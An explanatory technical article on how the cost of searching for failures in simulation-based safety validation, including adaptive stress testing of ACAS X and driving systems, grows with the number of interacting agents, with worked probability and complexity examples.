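# How the cost of searching for failures grows with the number of interacting agents

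## What a failure search does and how its cost is counted

Simulation-based safety validation means running an autonomous system in simulation, before it is deployed, to find the conditions under which it fails. Engineers use it for aircraft collision avoidance software, self-driving cars and other systems whose failures are too rare or too dangerous to look for in the real world. The tester varies what happens around the system (wind, sensor noise, the behaviour of other drivers or pilots), runs the simulation, checks for a failure and repeats. Most methods treat the system as a black box, which they can run but not inspect. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with formal verification, which can prove that no failure exists but often does not scale to large systems because it considers every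 possible execution.

In black-box testing, when several agents such as aircraft, cars or robots share a simulation, a failure may depend on what a few of them do at the same moment. The number of combinations a tester could try grows steeply with each added agent. Whether the cost of the search grows as steeply depends on what the tester is looking for, which agents the tester controls, and what counts as cost.

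### The parts of a search

ACAS X is a collision avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for airliners. It tracks nearby aircraft and, about 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, instructs the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched prototypes of ACAS X for failures in simulated encounters of two and three aircraft. Their set-up has everything a failure search needs.

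The *simulator* advances the encounter one second at a time, for at most 50 steps. One pass through the encounter is a *run*, and T is its number of steps. The *system under test* is the ACAS X software, and every aircraft in the encounter carries a copy. A *disturbance* is a choice the tester makes for an agent or for the environment at one step. Here the tester chooses whatever part of a pilot's command (acceleration, vertical rate, turn rate) the software's instructions leave open. The choices for all controlled agents at the same step form a *joint disturbance*. A *disturbance model* gives each choice a probability. Lee and colleagues used the Lincoln Laboratory Correlated Aircraft Encounter Model, a statistical model based on radar records of US air traffic. The *failure set* holds the states that count as failure, which here are near mid-air collisions. A near mid-air collision occurs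 when two aircraft are within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The *miss distance* measures how close a safe run came to failing. For aircraft, it is the distance between them at closest approach.

When a requirement is more complicated than "do not collide", testers often write it in a formal logic and replace the distance with *robustness*, a number that measures the margin by which a run satisfied the requirement.

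### Adaptive stress testing

A car coming the other way can always swerve into the tested car at the last moment, and a tester learns little from the crash. Adaptive stress testing (AST) therefore looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in failure. Lee and colleagues set this up as a Markov decision process, a standard model in which a decision-maker observes a state, picks an action, moves to a new state and collects a reward. The decision-maker here is the tester's algorithm and not the system under test. The state sₜ is the state of the whole simulation at step t, the action is the disturbance xₜ, and the simulator, with the tested software inside it, produces the next state. The objective is to

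maximise the product over all steps of p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the run ending in the failure set,

where p(xₜ | sₜ) is the probability density of disturbance xₜ in state sₜ under the disturbance model.

Reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards and have no direct way to handle the "subject to", so the reward has to carry the constraint as well:

- a fixed bonus R, if the run ends in failure;
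- minus the miss distance d, if the run ends without one;
- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at every step before the end.

The log-likelihood terms add up to the objective because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The bonus and the penalty enforce the constraint, as long as the gap between them is large enough. For example, one of the two-aircraft collisions that Lee and colleagues found has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, whose natural logarithm is about −40. If d is in feet, any safe run loses at least 100 points, so even this very unlikely failure scores better than a safe run with a log-likelihood near zero. Once the search has found a failure, it uses its remaining runs to look for a more likely one.

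Without the miss distance, safe runs differ in score only by their likelihood, so the search has nothing to guide it toward a failure until it finds one by chance. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies AST to a car approaching a crosswalk and penalizes each run without a collision by 10,000 points plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the nearest pedestrian. In its two-pedestrian scenario, the farther pedestrian's movements can change that penalty only through the car's reaction to them. A miss distance based on the closest pair therefore gives the search little guidance about how the other agents should move, which matters more as the number of agents grows.

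AST can use different search algorithms. Lee and colleagues used a tree search over the simulator's random seeds because the ACAS X software does not expose its internal state. Koren and colleagues compared tree search with a neural network trained to choose the disturbances.

### Three different jobs

Corso and colleagues distinguish three tasks. *Falsification* means finding any disturbance sequence that makes the system fail. *Most-likely failure analysis* means finding the most probable such sequence, which is the purpose of AST. *Failure probability estimation* means estimating p, the chance that one run under the disturbance model ends in failure.

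Falsification is the easiest to budget for because it stops at the first failure it finds. It is also its own research field, with a recurring competition, ARCH-COMP, where tools search for violations in benchmark control systems. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) counts eight tools in the 2025 results, one of which is uniform random sampling.

A search for the most likely failure can't stop at the first failure it finds, because a more likely one may exist elsewhere. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) explain that the most likely failure is worth finding because its likelihood is an upper bound on that of every other failure. They also warn that the search can settle on a local optimum, in which case the bound no longer holds.

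Estimating the failure probability p requires many failures. Plain random sampling takes 1/p runs on average to find the first failure, and about 100/p runs to estimate p with a standard error of 10% of p. Lee and colleagues cite a failure probability of 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ for a version of ACAS X on one large set of simulated encounters. At that probability, the first failure would take roughly 5,700 runs on average and the estimate roughly 570,000. Testers can reduce the number of runs needed for the estimate by importance sampling, which draws disturbances from a distribution that makes failure more common and then reweights the results, or by splitting, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare stages.

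The three costs can move in different directions. If an extra aircraft makes collisions more common, random sampling finds a first failure sooner and estimates p with fewer samples, but the search for the most likely failure has a larger space to cover. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) presents one algorithm for all three tasks, but a growth rate measured on one task still cannot be applied to the others.

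### Which agents the number counts

"The number of agents" can mean at least three things: the number present in the simulation (n), the number whose disturbances the search chooses (k, which is at most n), and the number that run the system under test.

In the ACAS X encounters, all three counts are equal because every aircraft carries the tested software and the search influences every pilot. Going from two aircraft to three raises all three counts, so comparing the two cases cannot show which increase mattered. At the crosswalk, only the car runs the tested software, so adding a second pedestrian raises n from 2 to 3 and k from 1 to 2 but leaves the number of tested agents at 1.

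The counts differ much more in *Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023). Thirty aircraft fly through a sector of airspace in each run. The search controls 1, 2 or 5 of them, and in the basic experiment the rest follow the learned separation system under test. Raising k from 1 to 5 therefore leaves n at 30 and lowers the number of tested aircraft from 29 to 25. (The paper itself uses n for the number of controlled aircraft.) The 30 aircraft are not all present from the start, because they enter four to six minutes apart, and each controlled aircraft receives information about only its five closest neighbours.

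Some simulator developers already separate two of these counts. *GPUDrive* (2024), a driving simulator, reports one speed for all agents and another for controllable agents only. The distinction matters because the simulator's work at each step depends on n, while the number of joint disturbances the search must choose among depends on k.

### Runs, steps, seconds

For their tree search, Lee and colleagues give the computation time as proportional to

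iterations × (time to initialise + steps per run × time per step),

where one iteration is one run. Their two-aircraft search used 2,000 iterations of at most 50 steps, hence up to 100,000 simulator steps for each starting position, and up to 10 million for the 100 starting positions they searched (arithmetic).

Published studies report different parts of this formula. ARCH-COMP compares tools by how often they succeed and the mean number of simulation runs they need, according to *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025). Counting runs is a fair way to compare tools on the same model, but it works poorly across models because the time per run can vary widely. In *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (2025), one iteration took 1.1 seconds on one model and 46.7 seconds on another.

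Koren and colleagues measured search effort by counting calls to the simulator's step function, which was the bottleneck. Their two algorithms had separate implementations, so comparing iterations or seconds would have been misleading. Lee and colleagues used wall-clock time because tree search does extra computation between runs that random sampling doesn't, and a count of runs would have left that out. Tree search found more collisions as the time limit increased, while random sampling found none within any limit they tried.

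*Time to first failure* is the number of runs, or of steps, until the search first produces a failure. It is the natural measure for falsification, but other figures are easily mistaken for it. Lee and colleagues set the 2,000 iterations above in advance, so a search may have found its first collision early and spent the remaining iterations improving it. Guo and colleagues report the average number of aircraft in conflict per run, which measures how much a trained search finds, not how long it took to reach that level.

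When the search is itself a learned policy, its training samples should be counted too. Guo and colleagues evaluated each setting over 200 runs, but the policy had already learned from other runs, and the paper doesn't report how many.

### How the cost of one step grows

More agents make each step slower even if the number of runs stays the same. The simulator has to at least move each of the n agents, which takes work proportional to n. It may also have to handle interactions between pairs. In the ACAS X simulation, each aircraft senses every intruder and the collision avoidance systems coordinate in pairs, so the natural count is the number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2, which is 1 for two aircraft, 3 for three and 190 for twenty.

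In most measurements, the cost of a simulation step grows roughly linearly with the number of agents. *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture* (2026) reports approximately linear cost for a driving simulator with up to 20 agents. In *GzDRL* (2026), a drone simulator running on a workstation slowed from 35,500 steps a second with 2 interacting drones to 3,200 with 20, about an elevenfold slowdown for ten times the drones. Such comparisons also depend on the hardware. A rival simulator that runs on graphics processors was faster than GzDRL with 20 drones on the workstation, and with as few as 5 on a laptop.

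The results are similar for larger populations. In *IR-SIM* (2026), a robot navigation simulator, the time per step grew 11-fold between 100 and 1,000 robots, compared with 17-fold in a competing simulator. Full work on every pair would have made it grow about 100-fold, because the number of pairs grows by that much. *ScaleSim* (2026) found roughly linear growth from 25 to 1,000 agents, even with language models driving the agents. Either these simulators avoid full work on every pair, or that work is still a small share of the total at these sizes.

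None of this growth is close to exponential. If the cost of a search does grow exponentially as agents are added, it must be because the number of runs does. The table shows how large the difference is, calculated by assuming that the cost follows each formula exactly.

| Growth | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents | 40 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, log₂ n | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| Linear, n | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
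| By pairs, n(n − 1)/2 | 10 | 45 | 190 | 780 |
| Exponential, 2ⁿ | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 trillion |

Linear growth and growth by pairs are both *polynomial*, meaning that some fixed power of n bounds the cost. Doubling the number of agents adds 1 to the logarithmic row, multiplies the pairs row by a little over four, and squares the exponential row. If the entries are in seconds, a search with 40 agents takes 13 minutes when cost grows with the pairs and about 35,000 years when it grows exponentially. A computer 1,000 times as fast lets a tester handle about 32 times as many agents when cost grows with the pairs, but only ten more agents when it grows as 2ⁿ.

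## How many joint disturbances there are, and the worst case

The argument that the number of runs must grow exponentially with the number of agents starts by counting joint disturbances. If each of the k controlled agents has A possible disturbances at a step, and no agent's choice restricts another's, the tester can choose from Aᵏ joint disturbances. A run of T steps has one joint disturbance at each step, so there are (Aᵏ)ᵀ = Aᵏᵀ possible sequences.

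As a worked example, let every controlled vehicle have three speed commands (slow down, hold, speed up) and let a run last 50 steps.

| Controlled agents, k | Joint disturbances at one step, 3ᵏ | Sequences over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 9 | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| 5 | 243 | 1.9 × 10¹¹⁹ |
| 10 | 59,049 | 3.6 × 10²³⁸ |
| 30 | about 2.06 × 10¹⁴ | 4.8 × 10⁷¹⁵ |

The last column depends only on the number of agents multiplied by the number of steps, so two agents over 50 steps have as many sequences as one agent over 100. Corso and colleagues say the biggest drawback of methods that optimise over whole sequences is that the search space grows exponentially with the length of the run. Adding agents worsens a problem that testers already have with one. Testers do find failures with one agent, so the size of the space alone can't determine how much work a search takes.

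Assuming three commands per agent also understates the number of joint disturbances, because real disturbances are usually continuous and have several components. In *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*, Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) used six numbers to describe the disturbance to a single pedestrian at each step: two components each of acceleration, position noise and velocity noise. Allowing only three values for each number would give 3⁶ = 729 possible disturbances per step for one pedestrian and 531,441 for two.

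### The worst case

Suppose that there are M sequences, that F of them fail, and that the tester knows nothing about which ones. The tester puts them in random order and runs them one at a time. The F failing sequences divide the M − F safe ones into F + 1 groups: those before the first failure, those between the first failure and the second, and so on up to those after the last. In a random order all the groups have the same expected size, (M − F)/(F + 1). The first failure comes directly after the first group, so its expected position is

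(M − F)/(F + 1) + 1 = (M + 1)/(F + 1).

A more sophisticated method can't improve on this if the failures are equally likely to be anywhere. Every run returns "safe" until one finds a failure, so even an adaptive method follows a list that could have been fixed in advance, and all lists without repeats do equally well.

With a single failing sequence, the formula gives (M + 1)/2, or about half the space. Computer scientists call this the Needle problem. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) defines a problem's *black-box complexity* as the expected number of evaluations that the best possible algorithm needs on the hardest instance. For a hidden string of b bits, the black-box complexity of Needle is 2ᵇ⁻¹ + 0.5, which is (M + 1)/2 with M = 2ᵇ. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021) concludes that no hill-climbing,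 evolutionary or ant-colony method can solve it in less than exponential time.

Suppose the failure in the speed-command example occurs if and only if all k vehicles speed up at one particular step. The tester then expects to need 29,525 runs with 10 controlled vehicles and about 10¹⁴ with 30. At a thousand runs a second, the search would take about 30 seconds with 10 vehicles and about 3,300 years with 30.

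Reinforcement learning has a similar worst case, even when the problem has structure that ought to help. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) constructs decision problems in which the value of each action is a linear function of d known features and the best action beats the second best by a fixed margin. A learner that has to play every episode from the start can still need a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and the number of steps. The construction relies on exponentially many actions, and it hides the answer much as Needle does, because the learner gets information about the best policy only by taking the best action or by surviving to the last step, and both are very unlikely.

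### Why a large space can be cheap to search

The length of the search, (M + 1)/(F + 1), depends on F as well as M. An extra agent multiplies M by A. If it also multiplies F by A, the search hardly gets longer.

Adding an agent that is irrelevant to the failure increases the number of joint disturbances but leaves the failing share unchanged. Suppose the tested car crashes if two particular vehicles both speed up, whatever the others do. With only those two vehicles controlled, one of the 9 joint disturbances causes a crash, and the expected position of the first failure in the search is 5. With five vehicles, 27 of the 243 cause a crash and the expected position is 8.7. With 10 or 30, it is 9.0. From two vehicles to 30, the number of joint disturbances grows by a factor of more than 10¹³, but the expected position less than doubles because the failing share stays at one in nine.

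When random testing can repeat tests, the expected number of tests up to the first failure doesn't depend on the size of the space. Chen, Kuo and Merkel (2004) showed in *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* that this number follows a geometric distribution, like the number of coin tosses up to the first head. Its mean is 1/p, as in plain random sampling, where p is the share of possible tests that fail. The number varies widely around that mean. When failures are rare, a tester who stops after the mean number of tests has about a 37% chance of having seen none.

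The same formula covers continuous disturbances, where M is infinite but the failing share is still defined. If the tester draws disturbances from the disturbance model instead of uniformly, that share becomes the failure probability p. Search effort therefore grows exponentially with the number of agents only if the failing share shrinks exponentially. Whether the share shrinks, stays the same or rises as agents are added depends on the system.

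### What feedback is worth

So far a run has returned only "failed" or "safe". A combination lock shows how many tries a little more information can save. If a lock with ten dials of ten digits each is silent until all ten digits are right, a burglar may have to try all 10¹⁰ codes. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit, the burglar can set one dial at a time and needs at most 100 tries. With k dials, the silent lock takes up to 10ᵏ tries and the clicking lock up to 10k, although both have the same number of codes.

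Testers usually get one score for the whole run rather than a separate signal from each agent, so a closer comparison is a lock that displays how many digits are right but not which ones. A burglar can still open it by turning one dial at a time and watching whether the number changes. The version with two digits per dial is a standard test problem called OneMax, which *Reducing the Arity in Unbiased Black-Box Complexity* (2012) defines as counting the positions where a guess agrees with a hidden string. It corresponds to the board game Mastermind with two colours.

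The best possible strategy for k positions needs on the order of k/log k guesses, according to *Playing Mastermind With Constant-Size Memory* (2011). Less capable methods do only slightly worse. On the order of k log k guesses are needed if each new guess must alter a single earlier one, without favouring any position or digit. Doerr and Lengler (2015), in *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions*, found that a number proportional to k is enough for a search with limited memory that uses only the ranking of its guesses. For 30 agents that each either brake or don't, the silent lock would take about 537 million runs on average, whereas a tester who can read the count and changes one agent's choice at a time would know the answer after 31 runs.

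### When miss distance helps and when it misleads

The reward in adaptive stress testing can include a term that distinguishes one safe run from another. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) treats this term as optional, but without it the reward gives the search no guidance toward a failure until it finds one. The term is usually miss distance, which lets the search work on one agent at a time if moving that agent in the right direction shortens the distance regardless of what the others do.

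Two converging aircraft come close to this ideal. Lee and colleagues chose the distance at closest approach because it falls steadily as the two trajectories move together. But it can rank safe runs in the wrong order. Suppose a failure means that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Two aircraft at the same altitude and 510 feet apart are then 10 feet from a failure. If one is instead 150 feet directly above the other, they are 50 feet from a failure, yet the straight-line distance ranks this second pair as much closer to failure than the first.

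Miss distance helps much less when a failure needs several agents at once and no partial arrangement brings it nearer. For example, a tested car in the middle lane of a motorway can avoid a braking car ahead by moving left or right, so it crashes only if the car ahead brakes while other cars block both sides. If only two of these three conditions hold, the tested car can still avoid a crash, so the miss distance may barely change until all three do. Miss distance can also mislead the search. If the tested car slows down whenever a neighbour boxes it in, blocking one lane increases the miss distance, steering the search towards leaving that lane open.

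Corso and colleagues note that robustness, the counterpart of miss distance for formal requirements, can change abruptly and that variables with large numerical values can dominate it. One remedy in their survey is to measure the robustness of each variable separately and let an algorithm decide which one to work on next.

Koren and Kochenderfer point out that the part of the reward that favors likely disturbances can also lead the search away from failures, because a mature system fails only after unlikely ones. They tested this on a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. In an easy scenario with miss distance in the reward, the average disturbance already led to a collision. In two harder scenarios, they removed miss distance and moved the pedestrian's starting point so that only unlikely disturbances would cause a collision. In one of these, they also doubled the number of steps to 100.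 They report that the go-explore algorithm found failures in hard-exploration scenarios where tree search and deep reinforcement learning did not. Because the starting point changed along with the reward, the experiment doesn't measure the value of miss distance on its own. It does show that a search can succeed without miss distance when the failing sequences are not completely isolated.

Go-explore saves points it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. Koren and Kochenderfer labelled each saved point by its time step and a rounded version of the latest disturbance. With three choices for each of k agents and 100 steps, this labelling would allow at most 100 × 3ᵏ different points, which is 300 for one agent and 5.9 million for ten. This limit still grows exponentially with the number of agents, but now only linearly with the run length.

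### One random seed for all agents

Lee and colleagues' tree search avoids listing joint disturbances. At each step, the algorithm gives the simulator a *seed*, a set of integers that fixes the output of its random number generator. The simulator then draws the whole joint disturbance, including a command for every pilot, from the disturbance model. The same sequence of seeds reproduces the same run, so the algorithm can return to an earlier point by replaying the seeds that led to it.

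Each branch of the search tree is one seed, which stands for a complete joint disturbance whether it moves two aircraft or thirty, so k appears nowhere in the algorithm. The number of agents does matter when the disturbances are explicit. Corso and colleagues describe a tree search that divides every component of the disturbance into intervals and gives each combination of intervals its own branch, so the number of possible branches multiplies with every added agent. Letting one agent act at a time is another way to keep the branching small.

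The supply of seeds is practically endless, which creates a different problem. If the search tried a new seed on every visit, it would never return to an old one and would never learn which were promising. *Progressive widening* prevents this by limiting the number of branches. In the aircraft study, a point in the tree with N visits received a new branch only if it had fewer than

0.5 × N^0.85

branches. Otherwise the search chose an existing branch, weighing the reward it had produced so far against how seldom the search had tried it.

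At the root, where every run starts, the rule allows about 177 branches after 1,000 iterations and about 320 after 2,000 (calculated from the rule). The search tries no other joint disturbances at the first step. If it spread 2,000 runs evenly over the 320 branches, each would get about six runs, enough for only about two branches at the second step. In practice, the search goes deeper where the rewards are better. Once a run passes the end of the tree, random seeds supply the rest of it.

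The size of the tree no longer depends on k, but it is still difficult to sample disturbances in which particular agents act together. Suppose that each agent brakes hard at the first step with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that 320 draws include one particular agent braking hard is 96%. For two particular agents braking together it is 3%, and for three it is 0.03%. The chance falls with the number of agents that have to act together and does not depend on how many other agents there are.

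Seeds also limit what the search can learn from feedback. Numerically similar seeds produce unrelated disturbances, and each new seed redraws every pilot's command for that step. The search can't keep one pilot's command and change another's, so feedback showing that nine out of ten commands were right would be of no use. It can, however, keep the early steps of a good run and redraw the later ones, building up a failure over time.

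### How much of the space a search covers

With three equally likely commands per agent, 320 draws would include about 73% of the 243 joint disturbances of five agents. For ten agents the share would be about 0.5%, and for 30 agents less than two in a trillion (arithmetic). These figures cover only the first step. Progressive widening converges to the best solution as the number of iterations increases, but we can't tell from that guarantee how many iterations a given problem needs. When the aircraft search ended without a collision, Lee and colleagues could not tell whether no collision was reachable or the search had missed one.

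Corso and colleagues describe measures of how evenly a set of tests fills the space of disturbance sequences. Testers can stop when such a measure gets close to 1, but with many agents it never will. When the space of sequences is too large, Corso and colleagues suggest measuring the coverage of simulator states instead. This removes the run length from the exponent, but if each agent's position and speed fall into g cells, n agents still have gⁿ joint states, and n now includes every agent present, not only the controlled ones. Many of those states may also be unreachable, so the tester doesn't know the maximum coverage that tests can reach.

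A bound on the probability of failure, p, avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the size of the space. A tester who makes 2,000 independent random runs under the disturbance model and sees no failure can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.15%, whether k is 2 or 30. The 2,000 iterations of a tree search don't support the same bound, because the search chooses later runs based on earlier ones.

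## How the chance of failure changes as agents are added

If each run has a probability p of failing, random testing takes 1/p runs on average to find the first failure, so adding an agent lengthens the search only if it makes failure rarer. Often an extra agent makes failure more likely, because it is one more thing to collide with.

Whether p rises or falls as agents are added depends mainly on how many agents have to go wrong before the system fails. In the formulas below, n is the number of agents and q is the small probability that a given pair collides during a run or, where stated, that a given agent makes an error. The numbers are worked examples unless they are attributed to a named study.

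### Any pair can fail

If each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs has the same chance q of colliding, independently of the others, a run is safe only if all the pairs stay safe. The failure probability is therefore

p = 1 − (1 − q)^(n(n − 1)/2).

With q = 10⁻⁵, the chance p that a run fails is 10⁻⁵ for two agents, 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ for ten and about 0.048 for 100. The expected number of runs to the first failure falls from 100,000 to about 2,200 and then to 21. While p is small, it is close to q times the number of pairs, so doubling the number of agents makes failure about four times as likely. Above about 450 agents, the average run contains more than one collision, and adding agents changes p little because most runs already fail.

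Pairs that share an agent are rarely independent. One faulty robot may hit several others in the same run, which concentrates the collisions in fewer runs. If collisions always came in groups of ten, 100 agents would fail in about one run in 200 instead of one in 21. For a given chance of collision per pair, the number of pairs sets an upper limit on p, and clustering lowers p below that limit.

### Several agents must err together

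Now let q be the chance that one agent errs during a run, and suppose that the system fails if any w agents err in the same run. There are C(n, w) ways to choose w agents from n, so

p ≈ C(n, w) × qʷ.

For w = 3 and q = 1%, the formula gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ for three agents, 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for ten and 0.004 for 30. The expected number of runs to the first failure falls from a million to roughly 8,000 and then 250. The formula counts some runs more than once, since a run in which four agents err contains four groups of three. At 100 agents, this makes its result of 0.16 about twice the exact value.

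A failure that needs more agents is much rarer to begin with, but its probability grows faster with n, because the number of groups of w agents grows roughly as nʷ. This growth occurs only if any w agents can cause the failure. If the failure needs three particular agents, p stays at q³ however many others are present. Traffic usually falls between these two cases, because only neighbouring cars can box a car in. Failure records are needed to estimate w in practice.

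If the system fails only when all n agents err, there is only one group and p = qⁿ. With q = 10%, finding the first failure takes an average of 100 runs with two agents, 100,000 with five and 10 billion with ten. The search grows exponentially because the chance of failure shrinks exponentially. If the disturbance model is accurate, the ten-agent system will fail just as rarely in use. A tester who can't find such a failure has therefore missed very little, unless the agents' errors have a common cause.

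All of this assumes that q stays fixed as n changes, which may be wrong. In *Split over n resource sharing problem*, Soma, Talamali and colleagues (2026) considered a designer who divides a fixed budget among n robots, so each robot is less capable when there are more of them. In their simulations of robots covering an area, each robot could break down permanently at any step, with probability β(1 − 1/n^α). For β = 0.1 and α = 0.1, that probability is zero for a single robot, about 2% per step for ten and 5% for 1,000. They assumed this curve rather than measuring it. If real robots behave similarly, failure becomes common faster than a count of pairs or groups suggests. The behaviour of the other agents can also change q, and Guo and colleagues measured failure rates in a 30-aircraft sector with more of the aircraft acting at random.

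### Redundant agents that vote

Engineers often add agents to make a system safer, by giving several of them the same task and taking the majority answer. If three agents err independently, each with probability q, the vote fails when two or three err, which has probability 3q² − 2q³. For q = 10%, that is 2.8%. As long as q is below one half, larger groups fail even less often, and the time to first failure grows exponentially with the number of agents.

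Common causes of failure stop that growth. Reliability engineers describe them with a *common-cause fraction*, γ, the share of an agent's failure probability q that comes from causes that make all the agents fail at once. The agents fail together with probability γq, and otherwise they fail independently at a slightly lower rate. The table compares fully independent agents with agents for which γ is 10%. In both columns, each agent alone fails 10% of the time.

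| Agents voting | Runs to first failure, independent | Runs to first failure, γ = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 36 | 30 |
| 5 | 117 | 61 |
| 9 | 1,122 | 95 |
| 21 | about 739,000 | 100 |

However many agents vote, the failure probability can't fall below γq, here 1%, so the expected number of runs to the first failure levels off at 100. A tester who assumed the agents fail independently would expect to need thousands of times as many runs as the 21-agent system takes.

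Failures among agents built on large language models probably have common causes. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes "monoculture collapse", in which agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs, and "conformity bias", in which agents reinforce one another's errors instead of checking them. The report doesn't give a value for γ.

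*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested a vote among three language-model agents. Each agent read a saved European Chemicals Agency web page and returned the hazard codes listed for a substance. The agents used GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model of the kind organisations run on their own computers. Each agent processed nine substances ten times. The researchers excluded three of the resulting 270 calls because of server errors. The vote kept every code that a majority of the agents reported. An answer counted as correct only if the whole set of codes matched the agency's.

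No agent failed on the two substances with a single code. On the seven substances with several codes, GPT-5-mini failed in 0 of 70 runs, Gemini in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. The vote failed in 1 of 70. It masked almost all the errors of the two weaker agents, but using GPT-5-mini alone would have produced no failures. The vote's one failure happened after a server error removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining agents then had to agree, and one of them had left out a code.

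If Gemini and Qwen had failed independently, about three runs would have contained a failure by both. None did, but this is weak evidence about common causes. All of Gemini's failures came from one substance and all of Qwen's from three others, and if these had been picked at random from the seven substances, the chance of no overlap would have been 4 in 7. Running the same page ten times is much less informative than running ten different pages.

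Tunctürk and colleagues therefore treated γ as an assumption and varied it from 0 to 1. With a voting rule that fails once in 1,000 uses, they estimated the system's failure probability at 3.6–6.2% with γ at 0 and 3.6–7.2% with γ at 1. γ had little effect because they applied it to the failure probability of the best agent, which was already low. The voting rule's failure rate mattered more. When it was 5%, the estimate rose to 8.3–10.8%, hardly better than the 8.2–12.6% for Gemini alone. Adding agents can't lower the voting rule's failure rate, so it sets another minimum on the system's chance of failure.

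### Fixed area and fixed density

The chance that two moving agents meet depends on how much room they have. Air traffic researchers calculate it with the *gas model*, which treats aircraft like gas molecules, any two of which are equally likely to collide. The model counts *conflicts*, which are predicted breaches of the minimum separation within some look-ahead time. Someone has to resolve a conflict, but it is not yet a collision.

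In two dimensions, an aircraft searches a strip of airspace ahead of it. The strip is 2S wide, where S is the minimum separation, and vt long, where v is the average relative speed of two aircraft and t is the look-ahead time. If the other aircraft are spread evenly over an area A, then

q = 2Svt/A, and the expected number of conflicts at any moment is q × n(n − 1)/2.

For example, aircraft flying at 400 knots in random directions have an average relative speed of about 509 knots. With a separation of 5 nautical miles and a look-ahead time of 5 minutes, the strip covers about 424 square nautical miles. In a region of 70,685 square nautical miles, q is 0.6%.

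If aircraft are added to the same area, the chance q that a given pair conflicts stays the same, so conflicts grow with the number of pairs. If the area grows with the number of aircraft, n, to keep the density fixed, q shrinks as 1/n and the number of conflicts is proportional to n − 1. Doubling the traffic roughly quadruples the conflicts in a fixed area and roughly doubles them at fixed density.

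In *Three-dimensional conflict count models for unstructured and layered airspace designs*, Sunil, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2018) tested a version of the model that includes climbing and descending aircraft. They simulated ten traffic levels, from 80 to 1,600 aircraft at a time, in a square region 400 nautical miles wide, and repeated each level ten times. The aircraft flew straight routes and did not avoid one another. Where aircraft could choose any route and altitude, the number of conflicts grew quadratically with the number of aircraft, and the model's prediction was 99.7% accurate. Jardin (2004) also found that a pair-based model closely matched the number of conflicts when aircraft did not manoeuvre to resolve them. The quadratic law is older and appears in *Analytical Models of Perceived Air Traffic Control Conflicts*, where the expected number of conflicts varies as the square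 of the traffic flow.

Sunil and colleagues varied the traffic in a region of fixed size, so their simulations tested the fixed-area law directly. They did not enlarge the region to test the fixed-density law, which follows from the same formula. They also counted conflicts, not failures of an avoidance system. For such a system, p is the number of conflicts multiplied by the chance that the system mishandles one, so p grows at the same rate as conflicts only if that chance stays the same in crowded airspace.

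Real traffic is less uniform than a gas. *Analyzing the Effect of Traffic Scenario Properties on Conflict Count Models* (Sunil, Þórđarson et al., 2018) relaxed the assumptions about speed, heading, altitude and density one at a time. Giving aircraft different speeds barely changed their average relative speed, but having them fly mostly in one direction lowered it. Relaxing some of the other assumptions made the model substantially underestimate conflicts, although numerical corrections restored its accuracy. In *An Empirically grounded Agent Based simulator for the Air Traffic Management* (2016), conflicts grew faster than the square of the number of flights, because the scenarios with more flights also had more of them in the air at similar times.

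Separating agents into groups can slow the growth in possible conflicts. *How Do Layered Airspace Design Parameters Affect Airspace Capacity and Safety?* (Hoekstra, Maas and colleagues, 2016) calculates the effect of dividing cruising aircraft among altitude layers. A hundred aircraft in one layer form 4,950 pairs. Spread evenly over ten layers, they form only 450 pairs that can meet. If designers add a layer for every ten aircraft, the number of possible conflicts grows in proportion to n, just as it does at fixed density.

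### Whose failure counts

So far, a run has counted as a failure if any two agents collided, but a test of one self-driving car usually counts only that car's collisions. A given agent belongs to n − 1 pairs, so its chance of a collision is about (n − 1)q. For air traffic, Hoekstra and colleagues similarly distinguish the conflict rate of the whole airspace, which grows quadratically with the number of aircraft, from the rate that one aircraft experiences, which grows linearly. With q = 10⁻⁵ and 100 agents, a run has a 4.8% chance of containing any collision but only a 0.1% chance of containing one that involves a given agent. At fixed density, a given agent's risk hardly changes as n grows, because the agent has about the same number of neighbours.

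*An Analytical Methodology for Quantifying Airspace Conflict Rate and Complexity* (2026) derives upper limits for the total conflict rate, which it uses as an indicator of controllers' workload, and for the conflict probability per aircraft, which it uses as an indicator of individual risk.

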